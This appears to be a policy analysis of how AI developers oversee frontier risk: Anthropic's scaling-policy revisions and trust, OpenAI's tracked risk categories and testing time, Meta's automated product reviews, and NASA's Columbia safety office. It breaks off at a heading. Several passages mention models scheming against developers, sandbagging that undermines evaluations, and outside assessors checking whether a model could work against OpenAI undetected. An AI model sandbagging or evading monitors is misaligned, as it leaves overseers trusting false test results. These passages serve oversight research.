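Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

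Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, and it paused some of its training that summer after the break-ins.

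The change weakened the internal reviewers. Under the old rule, if a reviewer proved that the safeguards for a dangerous model were inadequate, Anthropic was not allowed to release it. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer treat that proof as one of several considerations when they judge the risks and benefits, and they can release the model even if they accept everything the reviewer says.

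The new rule can be defended. The old one also let executives decide which risks were acceptable, and a promise that a company will drop under competitive pressure gives no lasting protection. Anthropic has also committed to saying publicly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals, the board and the trust must both agree. This requirement is an independent check on the argument executives would find most tempting, but its value depends on who decides whether the comparison played "a major role", which the policy does not specify.

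Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold now applies to a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic made the change in version 3.3, in May, and said the new wording matches the real threat more closely.

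That may be true, and a developer should be able to correct a badly drawn threshold. But readers can't easily tell whether a change fixes a mistake or just suits the developer if the people proposing it also have models near the old threshold. thezvi expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in a way they consider harmless, and argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher when a crossing is imminent. Anthropic's board has to approve such changes, so executives can't make them alone. An opinion from the internal reviewers, published with each change, would make the board's approval more informative.

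### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic issued a revised procedure to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route may prove the more useful addition, because an engineer who is unsure what the policy requires is unlikely to start by accusing a colleague.

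Under version 3.4, staff can choose between at least two recipients for a complaint, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a member of the board must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not it found them justified. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

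These are good protections, and the quarterly update is especially valuable because executives cannot keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. But Anthropic still investigates itself, and fewer things count as a breach now that its pledge to pause has ended. In 2025, an employee who believed Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could report a violation. In 2026, the same employee might find that the executives had written an honest report, weighed the benefits and broken no rule.

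About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were right, so it would not help that employee either.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the best claim to independence of any part of Anthropic's structure. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a Delaware trust, established in 2023, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares that are worth almost nothing but carry power over the board, which grows in stages to cover a majority of the directors. The trustees could eventually change who supervises the chief executive, which no internal team can do.

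Until 2026 the trust had little say over how Anthropic's risk reports were reviewed. Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave it regular briefings, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The approval power addresses a familiar weakness of auditing, in which a company picks an auditor who is unlikely to cause trouble.

A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals who do the work may not have one either, and they may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

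Unless the trust requests a full outside review, Anthropic has to obtain one only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. For every other report, Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review. The trust's new power is therefore the main way to compel a review of present models.

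The trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August report, as thezvi and The Next Web both point out. The trustees may have been satisfied with their briefings and the internal feedback, which the public does not see. But most of what they know comes from the company, and the August report disclosed several mistakes in training that an outsider could usefully have examined. thezvi says they should request a review next time at the latest. It would be sensible to do this while relations are good, so that the trustees and the company can settle the practical details before they have a serious disagreement about a model. Anthropic and METR needed several attempts to settle such details in 2025.

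## How many kinds of risk an evaluation team can test well

Reviewers of a risk report, whether employees or outsiders, depend on tests that someone else had the time and skill to run. A careful reviewer can point out that a test was shallow but can't supply the missing result. Evaluation teams have limited staff and often a launch date to meet, so each developer has to decide which dangers to test for and how thoroughly. OpenAI published its rules for making that choice in April 2025.

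### OpenAI's list of tracked risks

OpenAI uses the term "tracked category" for a danger that it measures before every release its Preparedness Framework covers. To qualify, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can describe a chain of events by which advanced AI leads to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or staff can build them, for abilities that closely follow the risk.
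- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's bar for severity, such as thousands of deaths.
- **Net new:** nobody could have done the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Three categories passed, and OpenAI moved several other risks off the tracked list.

| Risk | Treatment since April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
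|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with biological tests serving as the indicator for both | Biological attacks could do more harm |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Automation could greatly increase the number of attacks |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked; formerly part of "model autonomy" | AI progress could speed up faster than oversight can follow |
| Long-range autonomy; self-replication | Research categories; formerly part of "model autonomy" | Its accounts of how the harm would happen are still immature |
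| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Much of the expertise is classified, and weapons need material that is hard to get |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | It doesn't meet the criteria and needs remedies across society |

OpenAI promises to work on better tests and a better account of the threat for a research category, but it doesn't promise to measure the risk before each release. It didn't make persuasion even a research category, and said it would rely on its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

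Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. The company said these levels had played no part in its work. Evaluators now have fewer judgments to make, but outsiders have lost a published sign that a model is moving towards a dangerous level.

Under the measurability criterion, a risk that nobody can test well drops out of routine testing, even though the lack of a test doesn't make it less dangerous. OpenAI could reply that a bad test is worse than none, because executives may take a clean result as reassurance. That is a fair defence of the research categories, where staff are supposed to develop the missing tests, but it works less well for persuasion. OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. A propaganda campaign usually works slowly and alongside many other causes, so its harm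 may not be instantaneous, but if it changed the result of an election, the harm could be impossible to undo.

### Automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI also divided its testing into automated "scalable evaluations" and slower "deep dives" led by experts. The automated tests measure abilities that stand in for a dangerous one. For example, testers might ask a model why a laboratory procedure failed, because its answer is much quicker to check than whether it can help somebody grow a virus. The deep dives are meant to confirm that the automated tests measure the right things. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up.

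This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it depends on the automated tests being good at flagging dangerous models. If a model scores below the threshold that OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. A bad automated test can miss a danger and prevent the deep dive that would have found it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by setting a low threshold, though this would lead to some unnecessary deep dives.

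Under OpenAI's elicitation rules, staff should test the model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software available and in a version that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't commit to a number of experts or days. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the tests themselves and describes the tests in OpenAI's safety reports as uneven in quality.

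The pace of releases limits how long testing can take. When OpenAI announced the new rules, its framework was sixteen months old, and the company named six models and products, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, whose test results it had already published. A team testing only those six, one at a time, would have had less than three months for each, including the time to build the tests. OpenAI responded to the faster pace with more automation and did not set a minimum testing time.

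A few days of testing can be enough to raise concern, because one convincing success shows that a model can do something. OpenAI reached its August finding on Astra after only a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments. Failures are much harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more attempts. Rushed testing therefore does the most damage when the tests find no dangerous capability.

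### Harmful manipulation returns to the list

Persuasion reappeared in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. It also sets a much lower severity threshold, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

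The longer list led to little new testing of manipulation. OpenAI set out three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI treated nuclear weapons similarly. They appear in their category's heading, but the two higher levels describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeated its argument that nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information.

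OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. Whether a model's output becomes an influence operation depends on who is using it, how many accounts they control and what they do with the text, and a test before release shows none of this. But monitoring starts only after launch, so it can't give anyone a reason to postpone it. OpenAI could also run a fairly simple test before launch of whether the new model changes people's opinions more than the old one did.

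Flynn and colleagues announced in September 2025 that Google was expanding its risk domains, and its framework now includes manipulation. That doesn't show that Google tests for manipulation well, because a company can add a risk to its policy without assigning anyone to test for it before a launch, as OpenAI's two documents illustrate.

### Anthropic's rushed tests

The best published evidence that deadlines reduce the depth of testing comes from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best.

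Omitting repeated attempts can make a model look much less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves a step in making a weapon on one attempt in five. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had seriously underestimated its models. It was judging its own work, but it had disclosed the gaps in its internal capabilities report, and outsiders would have had trouble finding them.

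Anthropic's tests in one subject also weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that its policy described to allow for the growth of its models. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so staff had used observation and rough estimates instead. More time might not have fixed this, because nobody yet knew how to make such predictions properly.

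Anthropic had also promised to test its models every three months, and its latest round finished three days late. It said that its teams had used the delay to improve elicitation, which made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This explanation is believable, because if a few extra days visibly improved the tests, the deadline had probably been too tight. A sceptic could still say that the company missed a deadline and gave itself an easier one, since a three-day delay hardly requires three more months.

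Anthropic now schedules its Risk Reports every three to six months. In May 2026 it refined its rules for updates between reports when a single model changes the risk. The longer interval helps only if staff don't have to test a new model in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues put the average time between major releases at about 110 days, so evaluators who test each model before launch have less than four months for each one, regardless of the reporting schedule.

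### What developers tested in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison of recent tests. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The index's summaries of the companies' safety reports include the following tests.

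| Risk area | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse attempts with nine biology and two chemistry experts; virology tasks; evading DNA screening | Question sets, some with scores from PhD scientists for comparison; protein and DNA design; outside tests | Question sets; attack scenarios designed by experts; early results from an outside laboratory trial |
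| Cyberattacks | 35 hacking challenges; 1,507 tasks on known flaws; attacks on the Firefox browser; a UK government test | Hacking challenges; 15 simulated networks; a search for flaws in widely used software; three outside testers | 50 challenges, then harder attacks with several stages; outside tests |
| Automated AI research | Trend in overall capability; staff surveys; the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment | Four sets of tasks, including 41 real bugs and 20 past research bottlenecks | Five of the seven tasks in one benchmark; outside tests for sabotage |

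All three companies cover the same main subjects, but each tests some in much more depth than others. Anthropic had nine experts for biology and only two for chemistry. It based its conclusion on automated AI research partly on the view of the officer who also approves releases, and used scores on research tasks only as background. Google left out two of the seven research tasks because they required internet access. These choices may be reasonable, but a reader told only that each company had "tested for" AI research would not know how much the evidence differed.

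Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges that the results could no longer distinguish it from a better model, and Anthropic reported the same problem with nearly all its tests of this type. Evaluators then have to build harder tests even if the list of risks hasn't changed. A team that adds risks to its list therefore also takes on more work for every later model.

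On risk assessment, the experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and failed the other four companies. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Meta had run more tests than before but none for manipulation. The report ranks OpenAI first partly because it tests for more kinds of risk. If companies care about such rankings, they have some reason to add a superficial test for a new risk before improving a weak test for a risk they already cover.

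One reviewer complained that the developers defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't discuss how they chose them. The complaint about selection is unfair to OpenAI, which published its five criteria. The complaint about narrowness is stronger, because the reviewer argued that the usual list was out of touch with real risks, including deaths. A team that concentrates on a few catastrophic risks can test for each one more deeply, but it leaves other harms to colleagues who may have weaker procedures.

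The Future of Life Institute also found gaps in the depth of testing. It reported that none of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models it examined. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, so they measure the danger more directly than a set of questions does. However, the institute's own summary for Google lists early results from an outside laboratory uplift trial, which may have used an earlier model. Outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after employees had used them widely, too late to inform the decision to give employees access.

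The grades are weak evidence of how good the tests are. The institute relied mainly on what companies disclosed, so it couldn't always tell a poor test from a poorly described one. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each item. The descriptions of individual tests are more useful than the small differences between grades.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the best number of risk areas to test depends on how much time each one takes to start. Suppose an evaluation team has 60 expert-days before a launch, and each risk area independently has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. Testing an area for *t* days finds an existing flaw with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). Five days of testing would find about 39 per cent of flaws and twenty days about 86 per cent, so the early days in each area add more to the chance of finding a flaw than the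 later ones.

The expected number of flaws found is the number of areas, times 0.2, times the chance of finding a flaw that exists. With three areas, the team can spend twenty days on each and finds 0.52 flaws on average. With twelve areas, it can spend five days on each and finds 0.94. If starting a new area takes no time, the team should cover all twelve, because the first days in each area are the most productive.

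In practice, before the team can test an area of risk, somebody must learn how an attack might happen, find specialists, write the tasks and measure how well people do on them. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, experts wrote out 52 laboratory procedures and twelve PhD scientists provided a baseline. Suppose this preparation takes four days for each area.

| Preparation per area | Areas | Testing days per area | Expected flaws found | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
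|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 20 | 0.52 | 3% |
| None | 12 | 5 | 0.94 | 13% |
| Four days | 5 | 8 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Four days | 12 | 1 | 0.23 | 18% |

Preparing for twelve areas takes 48 of the 60 days, leaving one day to test each. The team then finds fewer than half as many flaws as it would with five areas. Under these assumptions, five is the best number, though four or six would be nearly as good.

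The last column follows from Bayes' rule. A flaw is present and missed with probability 0.2 × e^(−t/10), and the area is sound with probability 0.8. The chance that a flaw remains after a clean result is the first probability divided by the sum of both. With eight days of testing, a clean result cuts the chance of a flaw from 20 to 10 per cent. With one day, it cuts the chance only to 18 per cent, so executives learn little from the test. They might still feel much safer, because the team can truthfully report that it checked twelve areas and found nothing.

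The narrower plan has a serious drawback too. If all twelve risks are real, a team that tests five leaves the other seven at their original 20 per cent. An honest report would list those seven as untested, which readers would find less comfortable than twelve clean results but more informative.

### Severity, automation and shared methods

The example unrealistically treats all flaws as equally bad. Suppose a flaw in biology would do ten times as much harm as a flaw anywhere else, and that finding a flaw prevents the harm. With four days of preparation per area, the team should now cover only three areas, with about 31 days of testing in biology and eight in each of the other two. This supports OpenAI's decision to put biological tests ahead of chemical ones. It also means that a small change in what counts as severe can move weeks of work from one subject to another.

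Automation makes it more practical to test a longer list of risks. If automated tests found 30 per cent of flaws in all twelve areas without using any expert time, they would find 0.72 flaws on average, more than the experts find in five areas. But a clean automated result would lower the chance of a flaw in an area only from 20 to 15 per cent. It is therefore sensible to run automated tests everywhere and use the experts where the danger is greatest or the automated results are least trustworthy. OpenAI's division between scalable evaluations and deep dives is close to this.

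The plan works only if somebody keeps the automated tests up to date. Repeating a test won't reveal a danger that its designers left out, and a test that every new model passes easily no longer helps to rank them. Some of the expert time that automation saves at each release therefore goes back into maintaining the tests. Automated reviews of product changes, which Meta uses, have similar limits.

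Shared methods reduce preparation time. For instance, a version of the model that rarely refuses and software that lets the model use tools are useful in both biology and cybersecurity. If one four-day preparation served all twelve areas, the team would have nearly five days to test each and would expect to find 0.89 flaws, almost as many as if no preparation were needed. A company with good shared tools can therefore cover more areas than one where each group starts from scratch.

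But a mistake in a shared method affects every area that uses it, and sandbagging would do the same. In either case, the calculation would overstate how much twelve clean results were worth, because it assumed that the areas were independent. This is a reason to spend a good deal of expert time on how a model could undermine its tests.

OpenAI's outside assessors are now doing some of that work. According to ITPro, each has a narrow assignment. For example, METR is looking at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo is examining whether a model could work against OpenAI without being caught. thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will check, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's six people will spend four months on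 this, or roughly 500 working days, more than eight times the invented team's total. If they found that OpenAI's models could hide their abilities, the company would have to reconsider its clean results in biology too, although Apollo's work won't make the biology tests themselves any harder.

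## Meta's product risk reviews

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Microsoft's central office, by comparison, took in nearly 2,500 AI products and features in a year. Many of Meta's reviews concern ordinary changes to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, such as a new way to rank or share posts. Before a launch, the review should establish whether the change could expose users' data, harm minors, or spread violent or misleading content, a subject Meta calls "integrity".

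Since 2025, Meta has handled the volume of product risk reviews by automating most of the work and leaving difficult cases to people. Its privacy reviews also differ from the other companies' arrangements because a government order dictates how Meta's board and outsiders oversee them.

### The 2019 order

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reached an agreement with Facebook, as Meta was then called, about its handling of personal information. In 2019 the FTC alleged that the company had broken the agreement, partly by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but paid $5 billion and accepted new rules for twenty years. A federal judge approved these terms in April 2020.

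The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires the company to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and record the decision. If a change poses a material risk, for example because it is aimed at children or uses health data, staff must write a fuller statement that lists any known safeguards the company chose not to adopt and the reason for each. Managers must therefore record their own reasons, which the IIA's rules do not require.

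The order also created three checks on the people running the programme. A committee of independent directors oversees it, an outside assessor examines it every two years, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is complying.

| Part of independence | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The committee approves the compliance officers and the assessor, and Meta can remove them only with its consent; the FTC must also approve the assessor |
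| Reporting line | Compliance officers report every quarter to the chief executive and the assessor; management briefs the committee |
| Budget | No requirement |
| Access | The assessor receives all relevant material that is not legally privileged |
| Right to reach the board | The assessor meets the committee every quarter without management; compliance officers have no such right |
| Right to publish | The assessor's findings go to the FTC; nobody has to publish them |
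| Power to delay | The review must come before launch, but nobody has a veto |

These protections are stronger than those OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints. The directors on the privacy committee are also protected, because removing one takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, which the FTC (2019) noted is more than Zuckerberg controls. According to the FTC, a false certification can bring personal penalties, including criminal ones. The assessor may not base its findings mainly on what managers say.

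The order protects the programme's leaders much better than the staff who do the reviews. It sets no minimum number of reviewers, and it does not require a human to conduct reviews or a privacy specialist to decide whether a product launches. Meta could therefore automate reviews or let product managers make the final decision without clearly breaking the order, although the FTC might argue that a programme weakened in this way no longer protected users.

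The order also covers only privacy. In it, "integrity" means protecting data from corruption, not dealing with violent posts or falsehoods. The order gave no comparable protection to staff who reviewed those risks or risks to teenagers.

### How the automated process works

Huang reported in The Information that Meta's privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches, and that product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable (*Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*). Executives complained that the reviews had slowed the company down. Then, in May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described the new process, using internal documents.

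Under the old process, risk assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the areas of risk and the requirements for each. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the product team wants more feedback, but according to the internal slide, the product team decides whether a project gets this review. Decisions about products and data in the European Union stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

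According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Other outlets, including Fortune (2025), took this figure from NPR. It was the upper limit of a plan, and Meta has not said in its later accounts what share it automated. Protti used the same number internally for the share of cases in which product teams would get more say. The percentage counts changes regardless of their size, so the remaining 10 per cent could contain nearly all the danger if Meta sorts them well. If Meta automated 90 per cent of 20,000 reviews a year, the low end of "tens of thousands", people would still examine 2,000.

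Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity. This may be consistent with Meta's statement, because many changes in sensitive areas are trivial, but somebody still has to recognise the important ones.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, staff write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Problems the software flags and issues the rules don't cover go to a person. Jurnalul's *Meta înlocuiește oamenii cu IA pentru revizuirea confidențialității impuse de FTC* reported that a spokesperson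 still described the system that October as basic automation rather than the kind of AI that generates text.

By March 2026, Protti was describing a programme with "AI at its core". AI fills in documents, scans proposals and code for problems, and suggests solutions. In most cases it does a "first pass" and experts "double check" it for accuracy. Meta's goal is for manual work to be the fallback. Protti doesn't say whether experts check every first pass, which would keep people involved in every review, or only a small sample, such as one in fifty, which would mean Meta has largely done what NPR reported.

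### Cuts in the risk organisation

In October 2025, Protti announced layoffs in the risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) puts the number at more than 100 and cites reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing products. Meta said the changes reflected the maturity of its programme and would help it innovate faster. Meta also cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit the same day.

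Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Protti told employees Meta didn't "need as many roles" because of automation and global technical controls. Radical Compliance did not know how many compliance staff Meta had in total, so the loss of 100 people could have been a modest reduction or could have removed much of the expertise the new process depends on.

The 2019 order requires the chief privacy officer for product, the post Protti held, to be one of the compliance officers whom only the board committee can remove, so Zuckerberg could not simply dismiss him for objecting. But Protti led the automation and announced the cuts himself, and he may well have thought both were right. Job security lets the head of a unit resist executives, but it can't ensure that he disagrees with them, and it doesn't protect his staff if he agrees.

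### Whether people still see the difficult cases

There is a good argument for automation. Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI because people can do only so much, but that people must check it. Software also applies a rule about deleting data as reliably at the end of the week as at the start.

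The argument depends on the sorting, and in the process NPR described, the first information comes from the product team, which Meta judges partly on how fast it launches. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that such self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. For example, if engineers don't realise that strangers could use a new feature to find teenagers, they will truthfully answer that they know of no risk to young people.

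Sherman's assurance that people handle whatever the rules leave out has a similar weakness, because the software must first detect that a case falls outside the rules, and a new kind of danger may look like a routine change. The newer AI tools could help, since a scan of the code doesn't depend on the team's answers. The scan would improve on the questionnaire if it found dangers that the engineers missed.

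Whether the new process catches more serious risks depends on how well the software sorts the changes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Meta reviews 20,000 changes a year, of which 200 carry a serious risk. Under the old process, hurried reviewers look at everything and notice 60 per cent of the serious risks, or 120. Under the new one, software sends 2,000 changes to people, including 180 of the serious ones. The reviewers have more time for each and notice 80 per cent, or 144. But if the software sends them only 140 of the serious changes, they notice 112, fewer than under the old process. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 60 serious changes that the software didn't send them.

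The reviewers' 80 per cent also depends on them having more time for difficult cases. Meta cut staff, so it used at least some of the time that automation saved to reduce costs.

A sorting error can also hide a risk from the people whom the 2019 order put in charge. Only changes with a material privacy risk need the fuller written statement, and the summary that Zuckerberg reads each quarter covers only those statements. If Meta wrongly treats a change as minor, it appears in a long list of decisions but not in the summary. When Zuckerberg certifies that the company is complying, he may rely on the summary, his own knowledge, incident reports and assurances from staff. He could therefore certify compliance in good faith and be wrong, and the directors would probably not hear of the risk from management either.

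### Evidence on missed cases

Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that people haven't assessed. The most useful figure would be the share of these decisions that specialists reverse when they review a random sample without seeing the software's answer. Meta would need to report this separately for privacy, youth safety and integrity, because a good average could hide a poor result in one of them. It would also need to count the problems that emerged after launch and report how many came from changes no person had reviewed.

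The sample would have to be large. In the better version of the example, 20 serious risks remain among the 18,000 changes that the software clears. A random audit of 500 would have a 57 per cent chance of finding none of them, even if the auditors never made a mistake. They would need to check about 2,500 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, which is more than the 2,000 that people normally review. Meta could reduce this work by sampling more heavily from the changes where it expects mistakes, such as those that affect teenagers, but it would still need some random checks to find mistakes it did not expect.

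None of these figures appears in Protti's article, in Sherman's interview, or in the statements that NPR quotes. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving a number. One former employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously. This person was describing Meta before automation had taken full effect, so the remark suggests that human reviewers also missed a good deal. That is another reason to publish error rates for both methods.

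Meta should already have some evidence of how well its privacy reviews work, because the order requires it to test the effectiveness of its safeguards at least once a year, and the reviews are among those safeguards. The assessor also receives a list of all privacy decisions each quarter, so it could draw a random sample instead of relying on cases Meta chose, and have its own experts repeat those reviews.

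### New outside checks in 2026

A court settlement approved in August 2026 added an outside check on how Meta handles youth safety. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*, the states claimed that Meta had used addictive features to keep young users and had played down the risks. Meta denied the allegations but is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. Among other duties, it must restrict teenagers' use at night, limit their daily time and give parents more information.

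Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an outside auditor to examine whether Meta carries out these measures. The auditor will publish summaries, which the 2019 order does not require of the privacy assessor. But its task is to check the measures in the settlement, so it could find that Meta enforced every time limit and still learn little about how many risky new features the automated reviews had let through.

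Meta is disputing the FTC's authority over the privacy order. By mid-November 2026, a lawyer for the company had told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A ruling for Meta could make it harder for the FTC to update the order on its own, for instance to require human review or make Meta publish error rates.

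### Who tests Meta's frontier models

Meta used to have a separate Responsible AI team, which worked on the risks of AI itself. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, sending most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. According to the 2026 AI Safety Index, Meta's own staff now test its frontier models, but not for manipulation. Risk Review covers AI governance, but neither Protti nor Sherman mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities, so it is unclear from their accounts who could overrule the evaluators.

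In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its most capable models for federal security review, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on pre-release tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give it early access. The reviews are voluntary, and under an executive order of 2 June the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners. Without such an agreement, Meta had no government tester to catch, before launch, dangers that its own evaluators had missed.

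## NASA's safety office, bank risk officers and pollution auditors in Gujarat

AI developers have published rules for their oversight units, but almost nothing that shows whether a more independent unit would get better results. Three cases outside AI provide better evidence. After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, an official board investigated why NASA's safety staff had not helped prevent the accident. Two economists examined whether American banks with stronger risk officers did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran a randomised experiment on auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants and were paid by those plants.

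An accident investigation can show in detail how a check failed, but it covers only one organisation. The bank study covers dozens of companies, though each chose its own risk officer. Only the experiment can show fairly directly that changing the auditors' position changed what they reported.

### NASA's safety staff before the accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

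Safety staff sat on the teams that dealt with the foam strike but said very little, even though NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board blamed the staff's reticence on their dependence on the shuttle programme for both money and analysis.

NASA's space centres employed the safety experts, and the shuttle programme paid for their services. The programme's budget therefore determined how much checking it received, and the experts' jobs depended on its payments. A safety office at headquarters set policy and signed the certificate that cleared each flight, but it did not run the safety work on which its signature relied.

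The safety staff also could not do their own detailed analyses. In meetings, they could either accept the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information. Job security alone would not have solved this, because a safety officer nobody could fire would still have needed her own data to win the argument.

The arrangement also required one manager at the Johnson Space Center to give an independent opinion of his own work. He held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, which included advising the programme on safety and running the pre-launch safety review for headquarters.

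During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. They estimated the damage with a computer model meant for objects about one four-hundredth the size of the foam, and no safety officer questioned its use. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that managers should have required proof that the shuttle was safe. OpenAI's on-call staff also reversed the burden of proof when they let the June 2026 cyber test continue.

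### Warnings that NASA had already received

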